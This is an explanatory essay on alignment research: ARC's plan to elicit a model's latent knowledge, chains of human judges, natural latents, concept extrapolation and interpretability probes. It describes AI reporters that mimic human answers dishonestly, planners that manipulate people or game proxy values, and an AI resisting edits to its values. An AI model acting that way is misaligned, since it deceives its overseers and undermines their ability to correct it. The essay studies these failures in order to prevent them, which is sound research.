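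Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and says that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

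*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises the concern that a search for what makes a network perform well might miss a hidden scheme that doesn't affect performance, while a search that explained everything would waste effort on trivia. ARC replied in 2026 that it now has clearer and bolder answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

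Even with a complete explanation of why a network predicts a smiling Alice, we would need a rule that uses the explanation to score futures. Christiano still expects explanations to help define goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but says that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. Winer's list of the plan's ingredients includes a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. Winer calls choosing this function the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

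## Which facts about people a utility function needs

Even a perfectly honest reporter wouldn't give a planner its utility function. Unlike "Did Alice eat today?", the question "Is Alice's life going well?" may have no plain answer. In the appendices to their 2021 document, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a planner could do without one. The extraction function would return plain facts, such as whether people are safe, fed and really there, and people would work out for themselves, over time, what makes a life go well.

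A more ambitious plan would extract all of human values from the model. A model that predicts people well presumably contains a lot of information about what they want, so designers might try to turn it into a utility function. But a correct report of "human values" is much harder to define than a correct report of a diamond's location.

### Narrow questions

*Narrow elicitation* means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand, when the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" usually qualifies, but "Is that a strawberry?" doesn't if a machine has just assembled the object atom by atom, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. The AI doesn't have to explain events that lie beyond human concepts and may attribute them to chance.

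Whether Alice is happy can be a borderline question too, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a planner could avoid the borderline cases. They argue that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. Suppose the reporter can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether Alice is alive and well. If she goes to work and has lunch with a friend, the answer is "yes". If she lies on a drip that keeps her in permanent bliss, the answer is "unclear". A planner that accepts only "yes" would reject the drip, so nobody has to settle whether permanent bliss counts as being well.

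Taken literally, this is too strong, since dementia and grief make such questions unclear in ordinary life. It is more plausible as a rule against plans that turn clear cases into unclear ones. The rule would still exclude some good futures, such as one in which a new treatment wakes a patient from a coma with a different personality. Christiano and colleagues would accept delaying such futures, because they want the AI to keep people safe while people decide these things for themselves.

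### Why Alice looks well on camera

Suppose a predicted video shows Alice laughing at breakfast. The ordinary story behind it is that the AI met her needs, she went on with her life, and a working camera recorded her. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether that story is true or whether something else produced the same picture. They list several alternatives, and questions like those on the right might expose them:

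| What produced the picture | A question about its history |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced the camera's signal with a false one | Did this footage come from the camera? |
| The camera points at a moving picture of Alice | Is the light coming from a person or from a screen? |
| A machine built to look like Alice is eating breakfast | Is this the woman who lived here last year? |
| Someone has coached her to act happy | Would she be laughing if nobody had trained her to? |
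| Tiny computers control some of her neurons | Did she say that because she remembered it? |

Each alternative requires someone to do extra work. A screen can show anything, and this one shows Alice at breakfast only because someone chose that picture. The reporter only has to avoid labeling the ordinary story as true. It doesn't have to describe the trick, which might involve technology that no human understands. Asking where each warm figure came from would have exposed the mannequins in the house with the stove.

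Narrow questions can expose interference with a process that people recognise, but not a nudge to something they already regard as random. If someone asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", people expect no explanation beyond chance, so the reporter may answer "chance" even if a tiny machine nudged one of his neurons. If Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, people expect that he learned it and remembers it. That explanation is clearly false if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things.

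Asking about an object's or person's history can also avoid the problem of unclear definitions. Even if nobody can say whether an object on a plate counts as a strawberry, we can ask whether it grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on, back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. We could trace Alice in the same way, from the person at breakfast today back to the woman who lived in the house before the AI arrived.

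Even a mistaken concept may be good enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a murderer poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should say miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues admit the right answer is less certain here, because the concept is so poor. The concept of happiness might turn out to have similar faults.

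Like the Alignment Research Center's anomaly detectors, these questions could raise a false alarm about a new treatment. Christiano answers that a patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but needn't remain healthy for the normal reason. This distinction works well for the false signal and the screen. It is harder to apply to happiness, because a new antidepressant and a course of acting lessons both change how Alice's circumstances lead to her smile, but only the antidepressant makes her happier.

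### Clear questions, wrong answers

An AI can answer a clear question dishonestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables and that every question names exactly one of them. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. Suppose people mark every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. The paper proves that a training method may then produce a human simulator if it accepts any agent that performs as well as possible in training. It also proves that if people make mistakes during training too, and the AI can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every agent that performs as well as possible in training is a human simulator.

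The result covers methods that select agents by their behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out ARC's attempts to penalise reporters for how they work inside. But it applies to "Is Alice alive?" as much as to any question about wellbeing. A planner would also need more than honesty in this sense, because an honest AI would answer "yes" whether it was 51% or 99% sure that Alice is alive.

A planner that avoids unclear cases must recognise them. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's request for feedback, argues that recognising them already requires knowing what people value. One example from the discussion below the article is a plan for surgery that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would be sound, but the dog's molecules would be reversed too, so it couldn't live on any food on Earth and would starve. Moving or turning a dog does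 no harm, and neither does mirroring a diamond. The reporter would seem to need to know why the owner cares about the dog's health in order to see that "healthy" no longer means what she wants it to mean.

The article's general argument starts from a training method guaranteed to produce a reporter that never outputs a wrong "yes" and that outputs a correct "yes" in at least one case people can't label. People could add the new cases to the training set and train again. If every round added another case, the process could end only with a reporter that answered every case correctly, including some so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them.

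How people revise a concept depends on their purposes. The organisers of a paragliding event separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, then had to decide where to put an expert from another country who had no local licence. Such decisions require knowledge of people's purposes, and it is unclear where a reporter would get it, since the training data contain only factual answers. A reporter that stops before the strange cases needs the same knowledge to recognise when to stop.

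The article offers this as a reason to suspect that no such method exists, not as a proof. Commenters objected that the process could stop once it had covered the cases with clear answers, which is all that narrow elicitation requires. One added that the planner could leave the unclear cases unresolved and steer towards a future where the answer is plainly "yes". Another suggested that the reporter should be less confident about cases that are further from the ones people labelled.

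These replies address the general argument better than they address the dog example, because a reporter might confidently call the dog healthy. The owner could discover the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but she would have to think of that question. Someone who checked on the dog a few days later would notice the problem without having to think of the question, and ARC's proposal for a utility function relies on later judges like this.

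### A chain of judges

The simplest use of a reporter is to inform people who judge an AI's proposals. According to one answer in the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. The reporter would supply facts those people lack. But someone with all the facts about a plan may still not know whether its effects in a hundred years would be good.

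Christiano and colleagues therefore have each person judge only the near future and choose who judges next:

1. The AI considers many plans and predicts the world that each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain people who could judge on Alice's behalf, usually Alice herself a day later.
2. Alice asks narrow questions about what happens to these people over the next 24 hours. She then picks the one she would most trust to decide for her.
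3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick from the same set of worlds, whom the next person would pick, and so on for many steps.
4. The AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each plan, and chooses its action accordingly.

Alice can also pick someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks that another person is wiser.

In a two-step case, an AI runs Alice's household and must choose between three plans on Monday night. One plan is to sell a field she owns, and she doesn't know enough about the field to say whether that is wise. The scores run from 0 to 10.

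| Plan | Alice on Tuesday | Score from Monday's Alice | Alice on Wednesday | Score from the chosen Tuesday Alice | Plan's score from the chosen Wednesday Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door, keep the field | Rested and fed | 9 | Has a cold and has learned nothing new | 5 | 9 |
| Leave the door open, keep the field | Burgled, and too upset to eat | 2 | Still upset | 2 | 4 |
| Lock the door, sell the field | Rested, but skips breakfast to sign papers | 7 | Well, and has read the buyer's survey | 8 | 1 |

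Monday's Alice picks the Tuesday Alice in the top row, who has slept and eaten. The AI predicts that this Tuesday Alice, after asking about all three Wednesdays, would pick the Wednesday Alice in the bottom row, who is well and knows more about the field. This Wednesday Alice has learned from the survey that the field contains the spring that supplies the village, so she gives the sale a score of 1, even though she lives in the world where it happened. The AI therefore locks the door and keeps the field.

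The reporter had to answer questions about sleep, food and surveys, but not about how good a plan was. With thousands of steps, the later judges would have years to study questions that Monday's Alice can't state.

In the real world, an AI can't be sure which Alice a plan will produce, so each judge would have to choose a range of possible successors and give each a probability. Someone would then have to decide how to combine the judges' opinions. Each judge would also score how much she likes what is happening.

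An AI also couldn't predict in any detail what Alice will think in fifty years. Christiano and colleagues reply that it wouldn't need to, because whatever she comes to value, she will probably be unhappy if she has lost all her influence over what happens. So the AI would mostly keep her safe, acquire resources she could use for many purposes, and wait for her to decide. This assumes that an AI can easily enough keep people safe and fairly happy while competing for resources, and that the decisions can wait.

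### The paperclip advertisement

Suppose Alice watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has designed to make her love paperclips. Nothing looks wrong over the next few days, but five years later she decides, apparently after careful thought, to devote her life to making paperclips. Each judge in the chain may approve of the next, even though the last one wants paperclips. Christiano and colleagues call this *subtle manipulation*, and they don't expect narrow questions to expose it, because nobody understands how the advertisement works.

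One proposal relies on such manipulation being rare. Suppose Alice could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements that seemed equally harmless to her beforehand, and only the marketer's would make her want the town turned into paperclip factories. The Alice who watched that advertisement would give the factory plan a score of 100 and the town as it is a score of 0. The other 999 would give the plan 0 and the town as it is 70. The plan's average is 0.1 and the current town's is 69.93, so an AI that goes by the average leaves the town alone, even though no one has discovered the manipulation.

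For this to work, the AI has to consider what else the marketer might have shown her. An AI as capable as the marketer could perhaps do this. A less capable one would have to reason in general terms about what a manipulator might try. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible, but far from certain, that this would be enough.

The AI itself might also find it easier to manipulate Alice than to serve her. The chain removes much of this motive by having people in one possible future judge the others, as the Alice who had sold her field did, so making a world's inhabitants easy to please doesn't raise that world's score. Hibbard's proposal to judge one century by the values of another has a similar purpose.

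This protection gets weaker as the futures become stranger. A judge who can't make sense of a world may fall back on what its inhabitants say about it, and people who have been manipulated will say that all is well. Timing also matters, because if designers asked for Alice's opinion only after the AI had carried out its plan, they would be asking the paperclip enthusiast she had become.

Averaging can also give the wrong result without any manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that small changes to the air would slowly drive people mad, without any one day looking worse than the last. If the AI considered 1,000 mixtures of gases and only ordinary air kept Alice sane, her sane opinions would be the exception, just like the love of paperclips. They suggest giving more weight to conditions similar to the ones people have always lived in. They don't want to favour whatever would have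 happened by default, because a manipulator may have arranged it.

Someone would still have to say which resemblances matter. Schools and antibiotics are also new in human history, and few people think they have corrupted our judgment. The mirrored dog raises the same difficulty, because only someone who knows what a change does can tell whether it matters.

### Errors along the chain

Small chances of error could add up. If each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the decision to someone whose judgment has permanently gone wrong, the chance that this has happened is about 31% after ten years and about 84% after fifty.

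Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk. Everyone makes choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes that person will choose well. The chain adds an AI that acts on people's preferences, but they can still be as cautious about changing as they are now.

The comparison isn't exact, because in ordinary life nobody searches thousands of possible tomorrows for the one she likes best. A hard search tends to find tomorrows whose faults she can't see. The learned scorers that Bakshi and Bose tested failed this way. Christiano and colleagues mention the danger in a footnote and say that a judge who suspects it might prefer to delegate to a range of people instead of a single favourite.

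The chain also preserves faults that the first judge doesn't want to lose. A vindictive person might pick successors who stay vindictive. A commenter on ARC's plans worried about desires that people wish they didn't have, and about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead. Christiano and colleagues assume that participants are basically reasonable, so the scheme doesn't address people who aren't.

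Another difficulty is that the judges have to ask about worlds that may never exist. For example, the AI might have to predict what Alice would say next Tuesday if it locked the door tonight and sold the field on Friday. Any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly, so Christiano and colleagues think it might be able to answer. It is harder to say what would have happened if someone else, such as the marketer, had chosen differently. They expect this could remain an open problem even if someone found a way to get honest answers to every narrow question.

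### Beings that nobody can judge yet

Suppose a plan would create a new form of life. Christiano and colleagues give alien life as an example of something whose moral value people may lack the concepts to assess. The reporter doesn't have to answer how such creatures fare, because that isn't a narrow question. It is left to some later judge in the chain, and until then the AI acts on the moral views that people hold now.

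In principle, the last judge could condemn a plan that bred a billion of these creatures in misery. But since the AI can't predict a distant judge's opinions in detail, its choice would depend mostly on judges like Alice. If she has no opinion about the creatures, the plan scores no worse than one that never creates them. She could avoid this by preferring worlds without beings she doesn't understand. That preference wouldn't protect beings that already exist, and people still disagree about which animals can suffer.

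## Whether learned models contain concepts such as person and flourishing

Designers would not need a formula for people or a chain of judges if a good enough world model already contained variables for people and for how well they live. They would only have to find those variables and make the utility function depend on them. By 2015, researchers were arguing over whether an AI would learn the same concepts as people. They still disagree about that and about what a planner would do with those concepts.

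### Values about things in someone's model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses but that nobody observes directly. Eyes receive only light, and people infer from it that there are trees, cars and other people. Most of what people value is latent. A woman may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be alive and happy, though she will never find out whether he is. She may also want people she will never meet or even think about to be happy.

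Wentworth treats a person as an ideal agent who picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

value of a = E[u(Z) | a]

Z stands for the latent variables of her own model, and E for an average over what that model considers possible. An AI with a better model can't just use it to improve the average, because u takes Z as input and the better model may not contain those variables. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that part of Z. The AI can plan with her model, which may predict badly, or with its own, in which her utility may be undefined. The diamond maximiser had this problem when its own model changed, but here the two models differ from the start.

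Asking a person what she prefers doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the AI has her rank possible worlds from pictures of them. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, she will rank it as high as a peaceful world. She will give a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear on the news, so the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. If the AI has her rank its actions instead, she must predict their consequences herself, and some actions may not fit into her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

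So one has to know when a variable in her head corresponds to something outside it, and to what. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly do. The pattern people call a tree occurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern, and would predict better by doing so.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

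Sotala suggested in 2015 that there may be a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that very different learners would discover it. Part of the evidence came from networks that learned to represent words as lists of numbers. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", though nobody had trained the networks to produce this pattern. Sotala accepted the objection that these networks learned from human sentences and so might only have copied human categories.

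Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a broader version of the idea, holds that the structure of the environment leads many kinds of learner to the same high-level concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which a concept in one model must be recoverable from another.

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

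- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Any small region is enough to estimate it very precisely, and every region gives the same value. Once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about their motion in a distant one, because chaotic motion has removed the correlation between them.

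Suppose that a human and an AI assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and agree on the boundary between the two parts. Each explains the link between the parts with a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the human's variable is a function of every such variable the AI could use if and only if the human's variable is also redundant.

The "if" half holds because both parts carry the information in a redundant variable, and everything the parts have in common must go through the AI's variable. For the "only if" half, the AI could use X₁ itself as its variable, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own link with X₂. A human variable that is a function of every variable the AI might use must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

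Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med measure how far the AI's variable falls short of mediation. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about the human's variable, in bits, that remains after seeing one part. Then

uncertainty about the human's variable, given the AI's ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The human's variable is whether most of the first batch came up heads, and the AI's is the exact bias. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, so after seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits. Given the exact bias, the uncertainty about the human's variable is therefore at most about 0.12 bits,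 compared with 1 bit with no information.

The reverse translation fails because coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time usually both give a majority of heads. The majority also isn't a natural latent, because the batches remain correlated even when the majority is known. For example, if the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too. But a utility function only requires translating the AI's variable into the human's, which works if the AI's variable mediates and the human's is redundant.

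No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, so it is redundant only in the looser sense that, once one batch of flips is known, the other adds little information about it. A computer-checked proof from 2026 showed that whenever some variable approximately meets the looser conditions, a variable calculable from the data meets the strict ones with at most 1,771 times the total error. Later proofs cut the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that about 2 would be enough. The size of the factor matters in practice because 96 times an error of 0.01 bits is almost a whole bit.

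The translation theorem establishes that the AI's variable determines the human's, but not that the AI's model represents the human's variable anywhere. A complete atom-by-atom simulation of the gas trivially satisfies mediation, so it determines the temperature. But the function that computes the temperature from the simulation could still be as long as the direct translators that defeated ARC's complexity penalty. Wentworth and Lorell add that people and AIs would still have to do the hard work of matching words to variables.

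### Whether training produces the same variables

The natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the two parts, because every other mediator determines it. A network that has to predict X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel would therefore do well to send the natural latent and little else, rather than a larger variable that determines it. Wentworth and Lorell expect networks to do this but haven't proved it. As evidence, they point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so the babies must already have had most of the concept. They also note that engineers can merge separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found a category much like personhood in the language models BERT and ELMo without training on labels for it.

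*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA, a training method related to the one behind V-JEPA 2, recovers a world's hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, from observations that depend on them in complicated ways. The proof assumes that the variables change by fixed rules with added random noise. Among such worlds, the guarantee holds only if the variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A room's temperature might come close to that, but whether Alice is alive does not, because it has only two possible values.

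Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing examples from sufficiently varied categories, without knowing in advance what kinds of concept to look for. With less varied data, it can still identify some of them. In the house with the stove, human outlines and breathing always occurred together, so comparing the recorded states could not have separated them.

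### Is "person" a natural latent?

The answer depends on which parts of the world one compares. For Alice as an individual, the parts could be Alice at breakfast and Alice at dinner. Either is enough to recognise her by her face, voice or memories. For the category "person", the parts could be two large groups of people. Studying either group would teach the same general facts about how humans are built, how they talk and when they sleep. Given those facts, the details of one group reveal little about the other, apart from family ties and shared customs. So "person" looks about as natural as "dog", a standard example in Wentworth and Lorell's other work.

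However, the two groups share a description of typical people, which doesn't determine where the category ends. An embryo or a patient without brain activity fits some parts of the description but not others, and neither condition determines which parts are essential.

Alice's mood is harder to recover. Suppose she is content on half of days and low on the rest, and her mood lasts all day. She usually hums at breakfast and talks at dinner when she is content, and does neither when she is low, but each sign is wrong on 1% of days. Observing one meal then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about her mood. By the theorem, any variable that explains the link between the two meals leaves at most 0.16 bits, so the best guess based on it is wrong on at most 8% of days. If each sign is wrong on 10% of days, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, and the best guess could be wrong on as many as 47% of days, compared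 with 50% for a coin toss.

Using larger parts reduces errors. If her moods last a week, one part could be nine meals from the first half of the week and the other could be nine meals from the second half. The mood indicated by most of the nine signs in a part would then be wrong less than once in a thousand weeks. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping rolls of a die for the same reason.

But suppose that Alice hides her grief from her family all week. Her humming and her talk still agree, and the variable that connects them is how she has decided to appear. Someone who applied the two conditions to her behaviour at meals would find that variable and miss the grief. To find the grief, they would have to choose other parts, such as her sleep and her diary. The theorem takes the choice of parts as given, so designers can't use it to determine whether they have found how she feels or how she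 appears.

### Is "flourishing"?

For flourishing, the answer seems to depend on which theory of wellbeing is true. If flourishing consists in feeling good, it resembles Alice's mood. If it consists in having several separate goods, redundancy may fail. Suppose that a life goes well when it contains both knowledge and friendship, and that the two vary independently. Then we can't tell from Alice's friendships whether she has knowledge, so we can't tell from either part alone whether she has both. A quantity can be redundant over two independent parts only if it is constant. Real goods are correlated, since ill health can make people lose friends as well as work, but the guarantee is weaker when the correlation is loose.

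The parts could also be samples of what people say and write. Any large collection of modern English shows roughly what people call flourishing, so a model that predicts such text well should have learned the concept. This makes flourishing a natural concept for a learner that studies modern people, though one that studied only animals or only medieval Europe would have no reason to arrive at it.

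*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents relies on examples such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and rarely covers anything as fuzzy as friendship or goodness. It proposes monogamy and consciousness as harder tests but doesn't yet work through them. A commenter replied that some words include a judgment of good or bad in their definitions, and listed "flourishing" with "pest", "contamination" and "honesty". For instance, people hesitate to call an ambush in war dishonest, although it deceives the enemy, because they don't think it is wrong. If "flourishing" works this way, an AI could agree with us on every fact and prediction and still have no use for the boundary we draw around flourishing. Another commenter had the same worry about chairs, which vary greatly in shape and are alike mainly in being suitable for one person to sit on.

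The boundary may also move. *Changing Our Nature* (2023), a philosophical paper in the Aristotelian tradition, argues that putting the conditions of human flourishing into words in new ways can sometimes transform them. A variable that a model learned from today's speech could then become outdated even if the model had made no error.

Wentworth has distinguished values from the things people value. In an online discussion, he put the probability at 85% or higher that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He was less certain whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction. In the terms of the first section, this would be encouraging for h, which returns facts about people and their friendships, but V would still have to be settled in some other way. Whether it would also be encouraging for moods depends on how many traces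 they leave.

### Taking a concept beyond its examples

A planner can bring about situations unlike any it learned its concepts from. The 2022 argument against automated ontology identification was that no automatic procedure could safely extend a human concept to such situations from a finite set of factual examples. If one could, repeated rounds of training might produce a reporter that settled every case, however strange.

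That step also assumes that, however many cases the earlier rounds have settled, engineers can train a new predictor whose inner workings contain a simple test for at least one more. One reply accepts this only for clear cases. Some predictor plausibly represents whether a diamond is in a vault, but it is much less plausible that one represents what "in the vault" ought to mean after someone has ground the diamond to dust. If the strange conclusion follows only when the ambiguous cases are included, designers can leave those cases open and keep the procedure for the others.

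The procedure would still have to recognise where the clear cases end. A commenter suggested that some extensions are safe anyway, such as the logical consequences of the training examples. That is true but of limited use, because little about a new drug follows logically from records of patients who never took it. The argument's defenders acknowledged that they had not shown that repeated rounds would ever reach the remaining cases.

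Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on the preferences of irrational agents, doesn't look for a guarantee. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he uses *model splintering* for what happens when the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and *concept extrapolation* for extending the goal to the new situation. Sometimes there is one obvious way to extend it, as when someone paints a car a new colour, but there can be several. The old idea of temperature, for example, became one concept in physics, which relates energy to entropy, and another in the study of how warm people feel.

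In Armstrong's method, the AI notices when features that were linked in training no longer go together, and lists the possible rewards. In one test, the training pictures showed smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". If an AI rewarded for "happy" pictures gains the ability to change the text, it can write "happy" over an unsmiling face. The face and the word are then no longer linked, so the AI should produce one candidate reward based on faces and another based on words. People or some further rule would choose between them.

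The candidate features an AI lists depend on the data it has seen, even when that data is unlabelled. Armstrong describes images that each contain two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit would also sort the images. If the AI then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can vary separately while the curves within each digit stay together, so the useful candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit".

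This would have helped in the house with the stove, because the plan to fetch the mannequins leads to predicted states with outlines but no breathing. An AI that checked its plans for features separating in this way could have stopped and asked which feature mattered before it fetched anything, though it could not have answered the question itself. A realistic future might also separate hundreds of features at once, most of them irrelevant.

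Armstrong is more hopeful about happiness than this suggests. An AI trained on videos of happy people could best explain its rewards by supposing that the videos themselves are the goal, and it would then fill the universe with them. But he believes that for any AI with a good world model, "there are people out there, and they are happy" would be a strong second candidate, far ahead of hypotheses about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, designers could rule out the first candidate and get something close to what they wanted. He acknowledges that he hasn't proved this. In his formal framework, he can easily build examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, so he thinks the question calls for experiments. His favourite historical example of successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This is encouraging, but the people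 who did the extrapolating had values of their own, and they argued about it for over a century.

### Attaching value to the concept itself

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs that learn in the way the brain does, has proposed skipping the definition altogether. His model is a person who hears someone she admires declare that the moon is wonderful, and who becomes a devoted fan. In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a value. The value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. If "moon" is worth 10 to her and "poster" nothing, and each makes up half of the thought, then the thought of a moon poster is worth 5. (A plain average would also make her like the thought of someone blowing up the moon. Byrnes says that this thought gets a negative value, for technical reasons that the simple picture omits.)

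To do the same with an AI, designers would first let it learn about the world, including human language, until it had a concept of human flourishing. They would find the concept by recording which of the AI's internal units become active when a character in a video says the words "human flourishing". Then they would edit the AI's value function to give this activity an extremely high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. The AI would then judge its plans by how well they fit the concept.

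Byrnes chose flourishing over "being helpful and accepting correction" partly because the latter is hard to locate. Designers would have to identify when the AI is being sincerely helpful, and an AI with other motives could behave the same way. He avoided longer formulas, such as the total satisfaction of all conscious beings weighted by how conscious they are, because the plan needs a concept that the model holds as a single unit.

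Byrnes describes the plan as far from reliable and lists many ways it could fail. The active units might represent someone saying "human flourishing" in a video, though designers could guard against this by studying when else the units are active and what they connect to. The AI also has to learn the concept before it becomes able to resist the edit. It may come to value its means, such as acquiring resources, for their own sake. It might also object to people who changed themselves until they no longer fitted its idea of a human. As it learns more, the associations that make up "flourishing" may split into pieces, and Byrnes says the designers would then have no control over which piece the AI kept. Armstrong's method would at least stop the AI from making that choice without telling anyone.

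The plan reduces people's work because they only need to find one variable in the model, not say what a good life consists in. But it uses the concept for a purpose that training never tested. A concept that helps a model predict what people will say about lives like ours may not rank unfamiliar lives sensibly. If the commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* is right that "flourishing" contains a judgment, the AI would also adopt the average judgment of the people whose speech it learned from.

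### What a strong search finds

Suppose the designers have found a variable that follows flourishing closely but also rises a little when people talk about it:

activity = number of lives going well + 0.01 × number of times someone says "flourishing"

In a town where 1,000 lives go well and people say the word 200 times a day, the activity is 1,002, and no ordinary test would reveal a problem. Suppose a planner spends the town's budget to raise the activity as much as possible. Supporting one more good life costs as much as playing 10,000 recordings of the word. The life adds 1 to the activity, and the recordings add 100 if the variable counts them as speech. A weak planner that compared only the usual policies would still choose well, but a strong one would spend the budget on playing recordings.

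Abram Demski generalises the objection in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a 2021 sequel to Wentworth's post. He argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise, because optimising it is a good way to get what we value only if the approximation is quite close. Demski adds that even a perfect model of human judgment wouldn't solve this. A search for the possible world people would rate highest finds worlds that look good to people but may not be good, which he calls the problem of *siren worlds*.

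In answer to one version of this problem, Byrnes argues that the AI wouldn't trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, for the same reason that someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that a paper circle taped to her ceiling is the moon. She would judge that plan by what she values and believes now, and she now believes that the paper is not the moon. Similarly, an AI that understood the difference between loudspeakers and good lives might reject the loudspeakers when it thought the plan through.

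This works only as far as the AI's concept already draws the distinction. A commenter on Byrnes's plan pointed out that someone who can't tell a real smile from a pained one will in practice promote upturned lips, whatever she means to promote. The AI can make the same kind of mistake without deceiving itself, just by searching widely enough to reach a plan that its concept misjudges.

The objection also applies to natural latents, because their guarantee holds only while the parts of the world stay connected as before. Alice's humming and her talk at dinner reveal her mood because she produces both herself. A planner that wanted more of both could give her a drug that makes her hum and chatter while she feels as low as ever. Her humming and her talk would then each be misleading about her mood, so redundancy would fail and the theorem would no longer apply. If h read a variable that the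 model treats as the cause of her humming, the drug would leave the score unchanged, and the planner would have no reason to use it. The drug would raise the score if h read a variable that merely summarises the humming and the talk.

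## Experiments on reading facts out of learned models

For h to read the cause of Alice's humming instead of a summary of what she does, someone has to find that cause among the model's internal numbers. Researchers usually search for such things with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity.

### Probes and their controls

To build a probe for whether a room contains a person, a researcher runs the network on thousands of pictures for which the answer is known. For each picture she records the network's activity as a list of numbers z. A *linear probe* gives each picture a weighted sum as its score:

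score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights until rooms with people score high and empty rooms score low, without changing the network. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures. A nonlinear probe replaces the sum with a small network. Either kind could serve as one piece of h.

Researchers often report a probe's test results as an *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. For quantities such as position, researchers report R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for.

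A high score may reflect the probe's own abilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. Their check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

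If a probe finds people with 95% accuracy but also learns random labels for the same rooms with 90% accuracy, its success is weak evidence that the network represents people. On one grammatical task, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had a larger gap between accuracy on real and random labels than nonlinear probes with similar accuracy on the real labels.

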